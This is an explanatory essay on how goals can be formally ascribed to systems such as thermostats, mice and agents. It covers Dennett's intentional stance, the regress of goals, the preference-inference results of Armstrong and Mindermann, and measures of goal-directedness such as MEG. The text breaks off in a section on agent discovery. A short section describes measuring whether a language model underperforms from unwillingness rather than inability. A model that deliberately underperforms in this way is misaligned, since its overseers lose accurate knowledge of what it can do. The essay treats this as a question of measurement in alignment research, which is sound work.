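# How to ascribe goals to a system formally, and where the explanation of those goals stops

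## What a formal ascription of goals is, and why its explanation threatens never to end

A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room is colder than 20 degrees and off when it is warmer. Most people would say that it aims at 20 degrees. A formal ascription of goals makes this kind of claim according to explicit rules. It describes the behaviour of a system (an animal, a thermostat, a trained neural network) in precise terms, and states what the system is trying to bring about and what would make that statement false. Such rules are useful to philosophers of mind, biologists and AI researchers because they study systems whose goals nobody can look up.

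If we say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, we can ask why it has that goal. It has that goal because a householder who wanted to be comfortable set the dial to 20, and because an engineer wanted to make a device that householders could set. We can then ask why the engineer wanted that and why the householder likes warmth. Each answer mentions another goal, about which we can ask the same question. This series is the regress of goals, and a formalism for ascribing goals needs some account of where it ends.

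### Basic terms

A system's policy is the rule for how its outputs depend on its inputs. The thermostat's input is a sensor reading, its output is the state of a switch, and its policy is "on below 20, off otherwise". The policy also covers readings that never occur, so a record of the thermostat's behavior over one winter could not show all of it.

The environment is whatever turns the system's outputs into new inputs: here, the boiler, the radiators, the walls and the weather. The boundary between the system and the environment is partly a choice. If the boiler were counted as part of the system, the policy's output would be heat instead of a switch position.

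A utility function scores outcomes, with higher scores for better ones, and is the usual formal stand-in for a goal. If T is the room temperature at each hour of the night, a natural choice for the thermostat is

U = −Σ |T − 20|

A night spent at exactly 20 degrees scores zero, and an hour at 17 loses three points. Ascribing this goal to the thermostat means claiming that its policy scores well, or as well as any policy could, in its environment.

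A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on its causes. Let M be the sensor reading, D the dial setting, B the boiler (1 for on, 0 for off) and W the temperature outdoors. Then

- M = T
- B = 1 if M < D, and 0 otherwise
- next hour's T = T + a(W − T) + bB

where a measures how fast the room leaks heat and b how strongly the boiler warms it. An intervention replaces one of these equations from outside and leaves the others alone. Someone who holds a candle under the sensor replaces the first equation with M = 30, and the boiler goes off while the room cools. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, show with a garden sprinkler how interventions differ from correlations. Sprinklers run in hot weather and pavements near them are wet, but turning a sprinkler on under a dull sky wets the pavement without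 changing the weather. Goals call for this apparatus because a goal should explain what a system would do if things were otherwise.

### Three stances, and agents "as if"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known informal account of goal ascription in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He returned to it in *True Believers* (1981), which describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do.

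Taking the physical stance means working out what a thing consists of and applying the laws of physics. This always works in principle but is seldom practical. Taking the design stance means ignoring the material and assuming that the thing will do what its design requires. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of using a toaster, which can be described as putting bread in the slots, pushing down the lever and waiting, without referring to physics or mental states.

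To take the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. By default, one assumes that it believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as the candle. On this approach, the thermostat believes that the room is at 17 degrees, wants it at 20, and will therefore switch on the boiler. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour people could predict reliably and extensively by this strategy is a believer in the full sense, because there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being predictable in this way.

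Many philosophers see the thermostat as an embarrassing case for this view. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints John Searle's anecdote about asking the computer scientist John McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three: too hot, too cold and just right. Searle told the story as an example of exaggeration. But McCarthy (1980) held that ascribing beliefs is useful only where it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, not that telephones, light switches and calculators all believe things. He thought thermostats sometimes qualify, for instance when one tells a child that a candle will fool the thermostat about the room's temperature.

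In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter condition, that a goal must group together behaviour that no single mechanistic explanation covers. An animal's search for food meets this condition because the animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. A thermostat does badly by this standard, since one short mechanical explanation covers everything it does.

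One response is to ask whether we can consistently treat a system such as a thermostat as an agent, while leaving open whether true agency requires something more. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, call this the "as-if" approach. In their framework, the theorist knows the system's policy and looks for an imagined environment that would make sense of it. This environment receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings, and emits a success signal that the system cannot observe. If no other policy would give a higher probability of at least one success in that environment, the theorist may attribute to the system the goal of success and the belief that it lives there. For a thermostat, the environment might emit the success signal at dawn if the room had stayed within a degree of 20 all night.

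The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, and a policy will generally fit many imagined environments. McGregor and colleagues see this as a merit because it captures the observer's freedom in applying the stance. They also concede that their framework cannot yet rank the permissible ascriptions, so it cannot explain why "aims at 20 degrees" is a better description than some contrived alternative.

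### The regress, and two others that resemble it

Someone who asks why the thermostat aims at 20 degrees may want to know what further end the temperature serves. Each answer can then be explained by a further end, but among people these explanations soon run out. Dennett remarks that mentioning survival, food, comfort or the absence of pain usually ends the "Why?" game, because nobody needs an ulterior motive for wanting comfort. But the person may instead want to know what gave the system its goal. "Comfort for its own sake" doesn't answer that question, because the householder's desire for comfort also came from somewhere.

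The regress of goals concerns origins. It helps to call a goal derived if a system has it only because something else with goals gave it that goal. The thermostat's goal looks like a clear case. The trouble begins when one generalises from thermostats and holds all of the following:

1. Some systems have goals.
2. Every goal is derived.
3. Chains of conferral never run in a circle and never go back for ever.

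These claims cannot all be true. If a system has a goal, then by the second claim something else with goals conferred it, something else conferred that thing's goals, and so on. The series must either return to an earlier member or go on forever, and the third claim rules out both. An infinite series of past engineers is not a serious option, so three ways out remain. The first is to say that nothing literally has goals and that talk of goals is only convenient. The second is to say that some goals rest on facts other than conferral, such as a system's present structure or the history of selection behind it. The third is to allow a circle, perhaps in an organism whose parts keep one another going, and treat the organism as the source of its own goals.

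People sometimes confuse this regress, which leads back in time, with the homunculus regress, which leads inward. Suppose the dial position represents the thermostat's goal. If it could control the boiler only because something inside read the dial and wanted to comply, that reader would have a goal of its own and would need another reader inside it. A letter in The New York Review of Books defines the homunculus fallacy as explaining mental processes by tacitly supposing a "little man" in the head. According to the letter, people commit this fallacy when they describe the brain as something used for computation, because a commercial computer has a user outside it and the brain does not. An old-fashioned thermostat needs no inner reader. Turning the dial moves an electrical contact, and a metal strip bends as it warms and breaks the circuit. This explains how the goal operates now, but not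 how the contact came to be there.

The interpreter regress concerns whoever does the ascribing. If a system has a goal only because an observer treats it as having one, the observer, who has purposes in doing so, seems to need an observer too. Searle made a similar argument about computation. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* quotes his view that nothing is intrinsically a digital computer, because that description is always relative to someone who interprets the physics as symbols. McGregor and Chrisley also face this problem. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who has only physical concepts and show how she could arrive at something like the concepts of belief and goal while predicting an unfamiliar object. But they describe her as reasoning and wanting predictions. They acknowledge that a completely non-intentional account would have to explain what makes that description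 correct, and they set the problem aside.

Dennett answers that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success is an objective matter and it would work even if nobody tried it. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians with perfect physics could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without thinking of him as wanting anything, so perhaps he has desires only for observers as limited as we are. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Countless different finger movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market, and the Martians could see what those movements have in common only by recognising them as ways of placing an order. He adds that Martians who observe, theorise and communicate must view themselves as intentional systems. This last point shows that every interpreter has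 goals, but a regress would start only if another interpreter had to supply those goals, which the point does not show.

### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers usually discuss the origin of goals as part of a wider topic, intentionality, by which they mean the property of being about something. Bridewell explains that beliefs, hopes and desires all have this property, and that it is not the same as doing something on purpose. Goals have it too, because a goal is about a state of affairs, often one that does not yet exist.

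Searle divides intentionality into two kinds. A sentence has derived intentionality, since it is about snow only because speakers use it that way. The speakers' thoughts are about snow without anyone having given them that meaning, so their intentionality is original, or intrinsic. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle holds that the meaning of language rests on the more basic, biological intentionality of the mind and brain. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), he adds that causal features of the brain produce intentionality in humans and animals, and that running a program is never enough to produce it. His reason, given in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, is that programs are purely formal while minds have intrinsic content.

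Applied to goals, Searle's view implies that some goals are not derived from anyone else's. A thermostat gets its goal from the engineer and the householder, and the explanation ends with them because their own goals are underived. This does not yet provide a test for recognising which systems have underived goals. Searle takes it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes suffice for intentionality, so formalising his view would require finding out which causal features of those processes matter.

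Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality. He accepts that artefacts, such as a vending machine's coin detector, have only derived intentionality, and argues that the same is true of people. In his thought experiment, someone who wants to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to protect them. The robot must find energy, anticipate dangers and bargain with rival robots for four hundred years, so it will form projects that the sleeper never thought of, some of them against the sleeper's interests. Anyone who holds that no artefact has original intentionality must say that even these projects have only the derived kind. But if Richard Dawkins is right, natural selection built human beings as survival machines for their genes, and human purposes derive from the genes as the robot's derive from the sleeper.

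The objection to this is that genes want things only metaphorically, and it is hard to see how real purposes could derive from metaphorical ones. Dennett grants that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but maintains that it can still favour a design for one reason and not another, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood and not for the sound they make. His chain therefore ends in a process that has no literal goals, so he too, read strictly, gives up the claim that only something with goals can confer them. He does not add a point at which meaning becomes fully determinate. Where two interpretations of a person work about equally well, he is prepared to say that no fact settles which beliefs and desires the person has. Searle's side regards that as a reason to reject the theory. Someone building a formalism should be open about whether they accept this indeterminacy,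 since using rules that always return a single goal amounts to rejecting it.

### What a formalism has to do

The thermostat and the arguments around it yield five requirements for any formal ascription of goals.

1. It must exclude trivial fits. One can describe the lectern in a lecture room, to borrow an example from Dennett, as a rational agent that wants above all to stay where it is. The lectern duly stays, and nobody has learned anything. Utility functions make such descriptions easy to produce, because one can always write a function that gives the top score to whatever the system does.

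2. It must allow failure. When the boiler runs out of oil and the room sinks to 9 degrees, the thermostat still aims at 20. A rule that read the goal off the result would give 9. The candle is a failure of another sort, in which the boiler works perfectly and the sensor reading is false.

3. The goal must do causal work. If an electrician connects the switch to a cooling unit, an ordinary thermostat will go on closing it in a cold room and make the room colder. Its policy does not respond to what the switch brings about. The engineer's choice of wiring would have responded, had he known about the cooling unit, and a formalism should register the difference.

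4. It must state its frame: the variables, the boundary between system and environment, the period of time and the alternatives open to the system. Dennett observes that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. "Aims at 20 degrees" is therefore true of the mechanism only as connected to this sensor and this boiler.

5. Its chain of causes must end somewhere defensible. In a model with finitely many variables and no causal loops the chain has to stop, but it may stop merely because the modeller drew no more arrows. The thermostat's chain could break off at the dial, at the householder or at the engineer. A defensible ending comes with a reason why, at that point, the question of what conferred the goal either has an answer that mentions no further goal or no longer applies.

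## Exclude goals that fit any behaviour, and leave room for failure

Two of the five requirements are hard to meet together. An ascription must not fit every behaviour, but it must still hold when the system sometimes fails, as when the thermostat aims at 20 degrees in a house with no oil. To allow for failure, a theorist has to let the system hold false beliefs, plan badly or lack the means to succeed. But each of these allowances also makes it possible to ascribe goals the system doesn't have, because the theorist can always blame a mismatch between goal and behaviour on a strange belief or a strange way of planning.

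### How little it takes for a goal to fit

The as-if framework of McGregor and colleagues treats the system as perfectly rational and lets the theorist choose the imagined environment, so it shows how much false beliefs alone can explain. They call this environment, together with its success signal, a teleo-environment. An ascription is permissible if the system's policy is optimal for the teleo-environment, meaning that the policy maximises the probability of at least one success.

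Every policy passes this test. In a world where the success signal arrives at dawn with probability one half, whatever the system did during the night, all policies do equally well, so all are optimal. We can therefore say that a thermostat, a stone or a coin-tossing machine wants the dawn signal and believes that nothing it does makes any difference.

Requiring the system's policy to be the only optimal one for its goal does not rule out any deterministic policy, because McGregor and colleagues prove that every such policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. They construct a world in which the first deviation from the policy makes success permanently impossible. An ordinary thermostat and one wired backwards are each uniquely optimal in a different world of this kind.

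Policies that involve chance can't be uniquely optimal. Suppose a machine tosses a coin to choose between rules A and B. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for A and B. If that average is as high as any policy can reach, then A and B must each reach it too, so all three policies are optimal. The repaired test therefore separates deterministic systems from random ones, which isn't the distinction it was meant to draw.

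A system that acts at random can be uniquely optimal, however, if we compare it only with others that have the same limitations. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) illustrates this with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form, the driver has to leave the motorway at the second of two exits, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he exits with probability q each time, he succeeds with probability (1 − q)q, which is highest when q is one half. So among drivers with no memory, the one who tosses a fair coin at each exit is uniquely optimal. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits of this kind will help to explain why some ascriptions are better than others, though they describe their work on the question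 as only a start.

Requiring the ascription to stay consistent over time doesn't rule out contrived ascriptions either, because a theorist can keep updating one indefinitely without contradiction. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of it. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes that success has not yet happened. Suppose an agent can't tell whether it has succeeded and entered situation X, where action A would bring a second success, or failed and entered situation Y, where only action B works. Even if X is nine times as likely, the agent should choose B, because a second success would add nothing.

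The classical theorems of decision theory constrain an agent's goals much more tightly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from an agent's preferences between gambles and derive a utility function that is unique except for simple changes of scale. But they assume the preferences are known. When only behaviour is known, the goals we can ascribe to the agent can be of completely different kinds.

To state a contrived goal such as "doing exactly this, on pain of losing everything", one has to write out the behaviour itself. The goal therefore can't predict anything that its author hadn't already put into it.

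### Excusing mistakes lets every goal back in

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the other allowance, bad planning. They assume that the observer knows the environment but not how rational the observed person is. They explain the person's behaviour with a pair: a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. A pair fits if applying p to R yields the person's actual policy. They also assume that the observer already knows this whole policy, so watching for longer would add no information.

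For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces the policy when given the reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Take a case with two actions. Every evening Nora can smoke or refrain, and every evening she smokes. At least four pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for refraining | What the pair implies about Nora |
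|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She gets exactly what she wants |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She always does what she least wants |
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing |
| Mostly rational, but gives in to cravings | 0 | 1 | She would like to stop and can't |

Her friends would probably choose the last row. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate pairs, and one can construct them for any policy.

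The natural response to having too many hypotheses is to prefer the simplest, as scientists usually do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Given any pair that fits, a very short program recovers the policy, because it only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
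2. Given the policy, a very short program builds each degenerate pair. For the fully rational one, the program assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and then picks the highest reward.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols. So any planner and reward function that imply Nora wants to stop can be turned into a nearly equally simple pair that implies she hates stopping.

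The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Somebody could rig a language to give the correct pair a one-symbol name, but they would need to know the correct pair first. Other measures of simplicity also fail to single out the correct pair. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate pairs near the minimum complexity. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, while penalising only complicated planners favours the fully rational pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it admits hybrids that use one of them in half of the situations and another in the rest.

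Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to specify the size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions. These reasons are persuasive, but the proven result matters more, because it means that simplicity can favour the sensible pair only by a small margin even if the conjecture is false.

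This matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) about an assistant that doesn't know which reward function to serve. The assistant's regret is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret.

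They conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The economist's method of revealed preference makes one of them explicit, that people choose what they want. The method often works well enough, but taken literally it wrongly implies that a chess player who overlooks a winning move wanted to overlook it.

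Looking inside a system can help identify its goals, but it still requires assumptions. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Examining the procedure she follows would show which goal she has, but only if we already know which variable represents her estimate from the cards and which represents her reading of Bob.

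The theorem allows every conceivable planner, so we can avoid its result by restricting which planners are allowed. Both measures below fix a model of imperfect planning in advance, then assess how well a goal explains the behaviour under that model. Choosing the model introduces the normative assumption.

### Comparing the goal with a mechanical explanation

A goal can fit and still be the worse of two explanations. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this thought into a calculation. They consider two kinds of hypothesis about a system. If it is a device, some rule leads directly from its inputs to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and picks actions that serve it. Each kind contains many specific hypotheses, and the theorist averages the probability that they give to the observed behaviour, weighting each one by how plausible it was beforehand. Call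 these averages M(device) and M(agent). If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

An agent can make mistakes. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Each mistake therefore makes a goal less probable without ruling it out.

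Orseau and colleagues test this in a grid where a triangle moves in four directions among walls and four balloons. The agent hypotheses are that the triangle wants to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. The device hypotheses are rules that depend only on the square ahead and the last move. These two inputs combine into 24 possible contexts, which allow more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules.

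The formulas are easy to apply by hand. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, and each is the only best move towards the red balloon. The hypothesis that it wants the red balloon gives these steps a probability of 1/11, and since that is one of four equally weighted goals, M(agent) is at least 1/44. If all ten steps go in a straight line across empty squares, a device that keeps going would do the same, and M(device) is 1/286. The probability of an agent is then about 87%, which is not conclusive. If the path instead winds through a maze, the triangle sometimes goes straight on and sometimes turns in the same context. On one such path, with five steps taken after a move to the right, three after a move up and two after a move down, M(device) falls to about 1 in 1.3 million. The odds then favour an agent by roughly 30,000 to 1, because the goal accounts for all the turns and no simple rule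 about the square ahead does.

This is close to Jonathan Bennett's condition that a goal should group together behaviour that no single mechanism explains, but it comes in degrees. Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to three cases. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, so Newton's laws do better. For a thermostat, the rule and the goal are about equally short, so either could be the better explanation. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is purely reactive, but its rule is a huge list of numbers and "it wants to win at Go" takes one line, so the goal does better.

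The method deals with contrived goals by giving them less weight. In the version that covers all computable hypotheses, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight, so a goal that spells out the behaviour move by move gains nothing over a device that does the same. But the penalties must be set carefully. A device's program may itself contain a planner, in which case describing an agent as a device adds only the length of that planner. Conversely, if devices are penalised for their computing time but agents are not penalised for planning, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal.

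McGregor and colleagues think their theorem calls this approach into question. If every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal, agents don't behave in any special way that a test could detect. This is a good objection to the idea that behaviour alone can distinguish agents from devices. It is weaker against Orseau and colleagues, who claim only to compute a subjective probability that depends on the observer's prior weights. Those weights, not the behaviour, exclude the contrived goals. The drawback is that the observer becomes part of the explanation of why the system counts as having a goal.

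### Measuring how much a goal helps prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the goal with pure chance instead of with a mechanism. Its measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy measures how random a policy is. To calculate MEG, one chooses a decision D and a utility function U, then proceeds as follows.

1. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. These policies form the set Π(U). They represent agents with the goal U at every level of competence, and being as random as possible ensures that they involve no further assumptions.
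2. Find the member of the set that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Subtract the score that one would get by treating all options as equally likely.

In symbols, for a system with policy π,

MEG(π) = max over π′ in Π(U) of E[ Σ ( ln π′(D | inputs to D) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of options at each one, and E is the expectation over what the system does when it follows π.

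Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or the right end with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. For a single decision, the policies in Π(U) choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β stands for competence. The probability of going towards the cheese is then e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The best prediction matches the actual 80%, which requires β = ln 2. Its expected log probability is

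0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The difference is ln 2 minus the entropy of (0.8, 0.2), or about 0.19 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Twenty independent choices by the 80% mouse would add up to about 3.9 nats, which typically favours the cheese hypothesis by a factor of nearly 50.

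The score stays the same if we double all the utilities or add a constant to them, as it should, because the units of utility are arbitrary. If we plugged a utility function straight into the older method that MEG adapts, the mouse would look more directed towards twice the cheese utility than towards the cheese utility itself.

Behaviour that is worse than chance can still get a positive score. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this in a footnote on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the performance was an accident. They add that one could make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random, but they leave it positive for simplicity.

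The unsigned measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to avoid it, which is a milder form of the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner. Adding the sign distinguishes them by assuming that agents do better than chance at what they want. This normative assumption is reasonable but not always true. If a candle is placed under a thermostat's sensor for a single cold hour, the boiler stays off, which is the worst choice for keeping the room at 20 degrees. The unsigned measure gives the thermostat the maximum score for that goal, while the signed one treats it as working against the goal. Neither measure can represent the natural description, that the thermostat has the goal and a false reading.

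MEG tolerates noise better than systematic error. If a mouse wants cheese but always turns right because it is convinced the cheese is there, it finds the cheese half of the time and scores 0. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same criticism of models of noisy rationality, because people's mistakes are often systematic.

MEG must also rule out trivial fits. If the theorist doesn't know the utility function, they can name a set of target variables and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. But if the targets include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs. The targets should be things in the world that the actions affect.

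They tested MEG in a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. A policy that makes 10% of its moves at random scored 2.4 for the environment's reward function and 26.1 for the best utility function a small neural network could find. At 50% random moves these scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% to 0.008 and 0.091. The score for the environment's reward function may be so low because the noisy agents in MEG's model seldom make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while this policy is as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

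In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier to reach by adding goal squares. The optimal policy scored 37.8 with respect to the true reward with one goal square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. Success is weaker evidence of trying when many policies succeed. The score for the best utility function found stayed between 32 and 36 in all four cases, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal region and so looked like an agent with a narrower goal. With one goal square, this score averaged 34.3, slightly lower than the score for the true reward. That shouldn't happen if the search covers the true reward and finds the best utility function, but they warn that their search may miss the best function and gives only a lower bound.

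### Missing cheese and goals within goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective. In one example, they remove the cheese from the maze. No strategy can then obtain it, so every strategy is equally good, and wandering at random is indistinguishable from an optimal search. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

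MacDermott and colleagues prove that a decision scores zero for a utility function it has no causal influence on. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves that utility is the uniform one, which predicts no better than chance. A stone scores zero, and so does the mouse without cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard find this reply unsatisfactory because, in a maze without cheese, zero is also the highest score that any behaviour could get. They argue that the result shows only that all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese, not that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right that a score of zero doesn't show the absence of a goal, but MacDermott and colleagues agree, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Finding out whether the mouse wants cheese requires a maze that contains some. The original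 charge of permissiveness still fails, because giving every behaviour a score of zero doesn't attribute the goal to any system.

In a further variant, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the score is zero however one draws the causal diagram, because the proof requires only that all policies have equal expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest instead that the result depends on how one formalises "affecting" the utility function, since the mouse's choices lead to different states with the same utility.

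Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. For any goal there is a more specific one that adds a further condition, and the behaviour may fit both. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now, secure it for later, or just stop being hungry. Someone might aim to win a tennis match, or to win it by a certain margin.

Experiments can settle some of these questions. If the experimenter swaps the cheddar for mozzarella and the mouse loses interest, it wanted something more specific than cheese. MEG can reflect such differences. In the cliff experiment, the narrower goal scored higher when the agent consistently went for one part of the goal region. But if the maze only ever contains cheddar, "cheddar" and "cheese" pick out the same outcomes, so they must get the same score.

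Other questions can't be answered with the measure even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later. If moving left or right affects the mouse's hunger only through whether it gets cheese, the mouse can't score higher for a full stomach than for cheese. Some goals also can't be separated by any framework based only on behaviour. McGregor and colleagues point out that one can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Similarly, one can want the jar to contain seven biscuits without wanting the square of the number to be 49, even though both goals fit the same behaviour.

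Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure treats everything outside the system as chance. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the rule the other follows. The theorist then has to use game theory, which requires its own assumptions about what the players know, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

They infer that a score reveals only how well a modelling framework fits a system, and not a property of the system. Their premises support only the weaker conclusion that the score depends on the chosen variables, options and environment, so a formal ascription has to state these as its frame. Once they are fixed, the mouse's score is fixed too, whether it is 0.19 or 0.69. One can test for the goal "cheese at the end of this corridor, as opposed to no cheese", even if one can't test for "cheese" on its own.

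### Unable or unwilling

A weak system may do badly at a task because it can't do better or because it isn't trying. Behavioural measures tend not to distinguish the two. A language model that fails to finish a long assignment would get a low score in either case.

In *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate a model's capabilities from its willingness to use them. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the method first estimates the model's capabilities in controlled settings, then computes the best behaviour open to a system with exactly those capabilities. Comparing the model's actual behaviour with this optimum shows how willing it is to use its capabilities.

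Suppose a model has to find a figure in a document and then use it in a calculation. When the steps are tested separately, it finds the figure 90% of the time and gets the calculation right 80% of the time. If the two steps are independent, a model that made full use of these abilities would complete the task 72% of the time. A model that completes it 70% of the time is therefore doing nearly as well as its abilities allow, although it fails quite often. One that completes it 36% of the time is doing half as well as its abilities allow, and its limitations at the separate steps don't explain the gap between 36% and 72%.

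This method leaves room for failure in a way the other measures don't, because it compares what a system does with what that system could have done. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that it could in theory handle their example of a stone, whose best possible behaviour is severely limited. But we can infer unwillingness from a shortfall only if we have measured every relevant ability. Keeping track of a plan across several steps is itself an ability, and a model may pass each step in isolation and still be unable to combine them. The method also needs a task to start from, so it can show how hard a model works at a given goal, but it doesn't search for goals that nobody has thought of.

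### Recognising the faults in practice

Testing a formalism on altered data can reveal most of these faults. For example, one can shuffle the switch positions in a thermostat's winter record so that they no longer match the temperatures. The goal of 20 degrees should then explain almost nothing. If the procedure returns another goal that explains the shuffled record as well as 20 degrees explained the original, it would have found a goal in anything. A similar check is to infer the goal from the record through January and use it to predict February. Goals that merely copy the recorded behaviour fail this check because they give no prediction for February.

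Another easy test is to reverse the sign of the proposed goal. If "keep the room at 20 degrees" and "keep the room as far from 20 as possible" get the same score, the formalism needs an explicit assumption about the system's competence, and its users should know that assumption.

A method of ascribing goals leaves too little room for failure if it lowers the ascribed goal to match the temperature when the oil runs out. Systematic errors are harder to spot because they look like preferences. If heat from a candle makes the thermostat leave the boiler off night after night, an observer will infer a preference for the cold. Removing the candle and observing again would correct this mistake. Changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes too can reveal more than any score taken in a single setting.

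Interpreting a score of zero requires knowing how high the score could have been. If no behaviour could have scored above zero in that environment, the test could not have detected the goal. If a high score was possible but beyond the system's abilities, the zero reflects those limits and is weak evidence about what the system was trying to do.

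## Choose the variables and test whether the system acts for the sake of the goal

A rock has fallen into a drainpipe and happens to be exactly the right size to block it. If we treat the rock's size as its output and a dry outlet as its goal, no other output would serve that goal better. But nobody thinks the rock is trying to stop the water. Studying the blocked pipe more closely wouldn't show whether it was blocked on purpose, because something that blocks pipes on purpose might look just the same as the rock unless the pipe were wider.

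*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on this idea: roughly, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes the test, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock fails, because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

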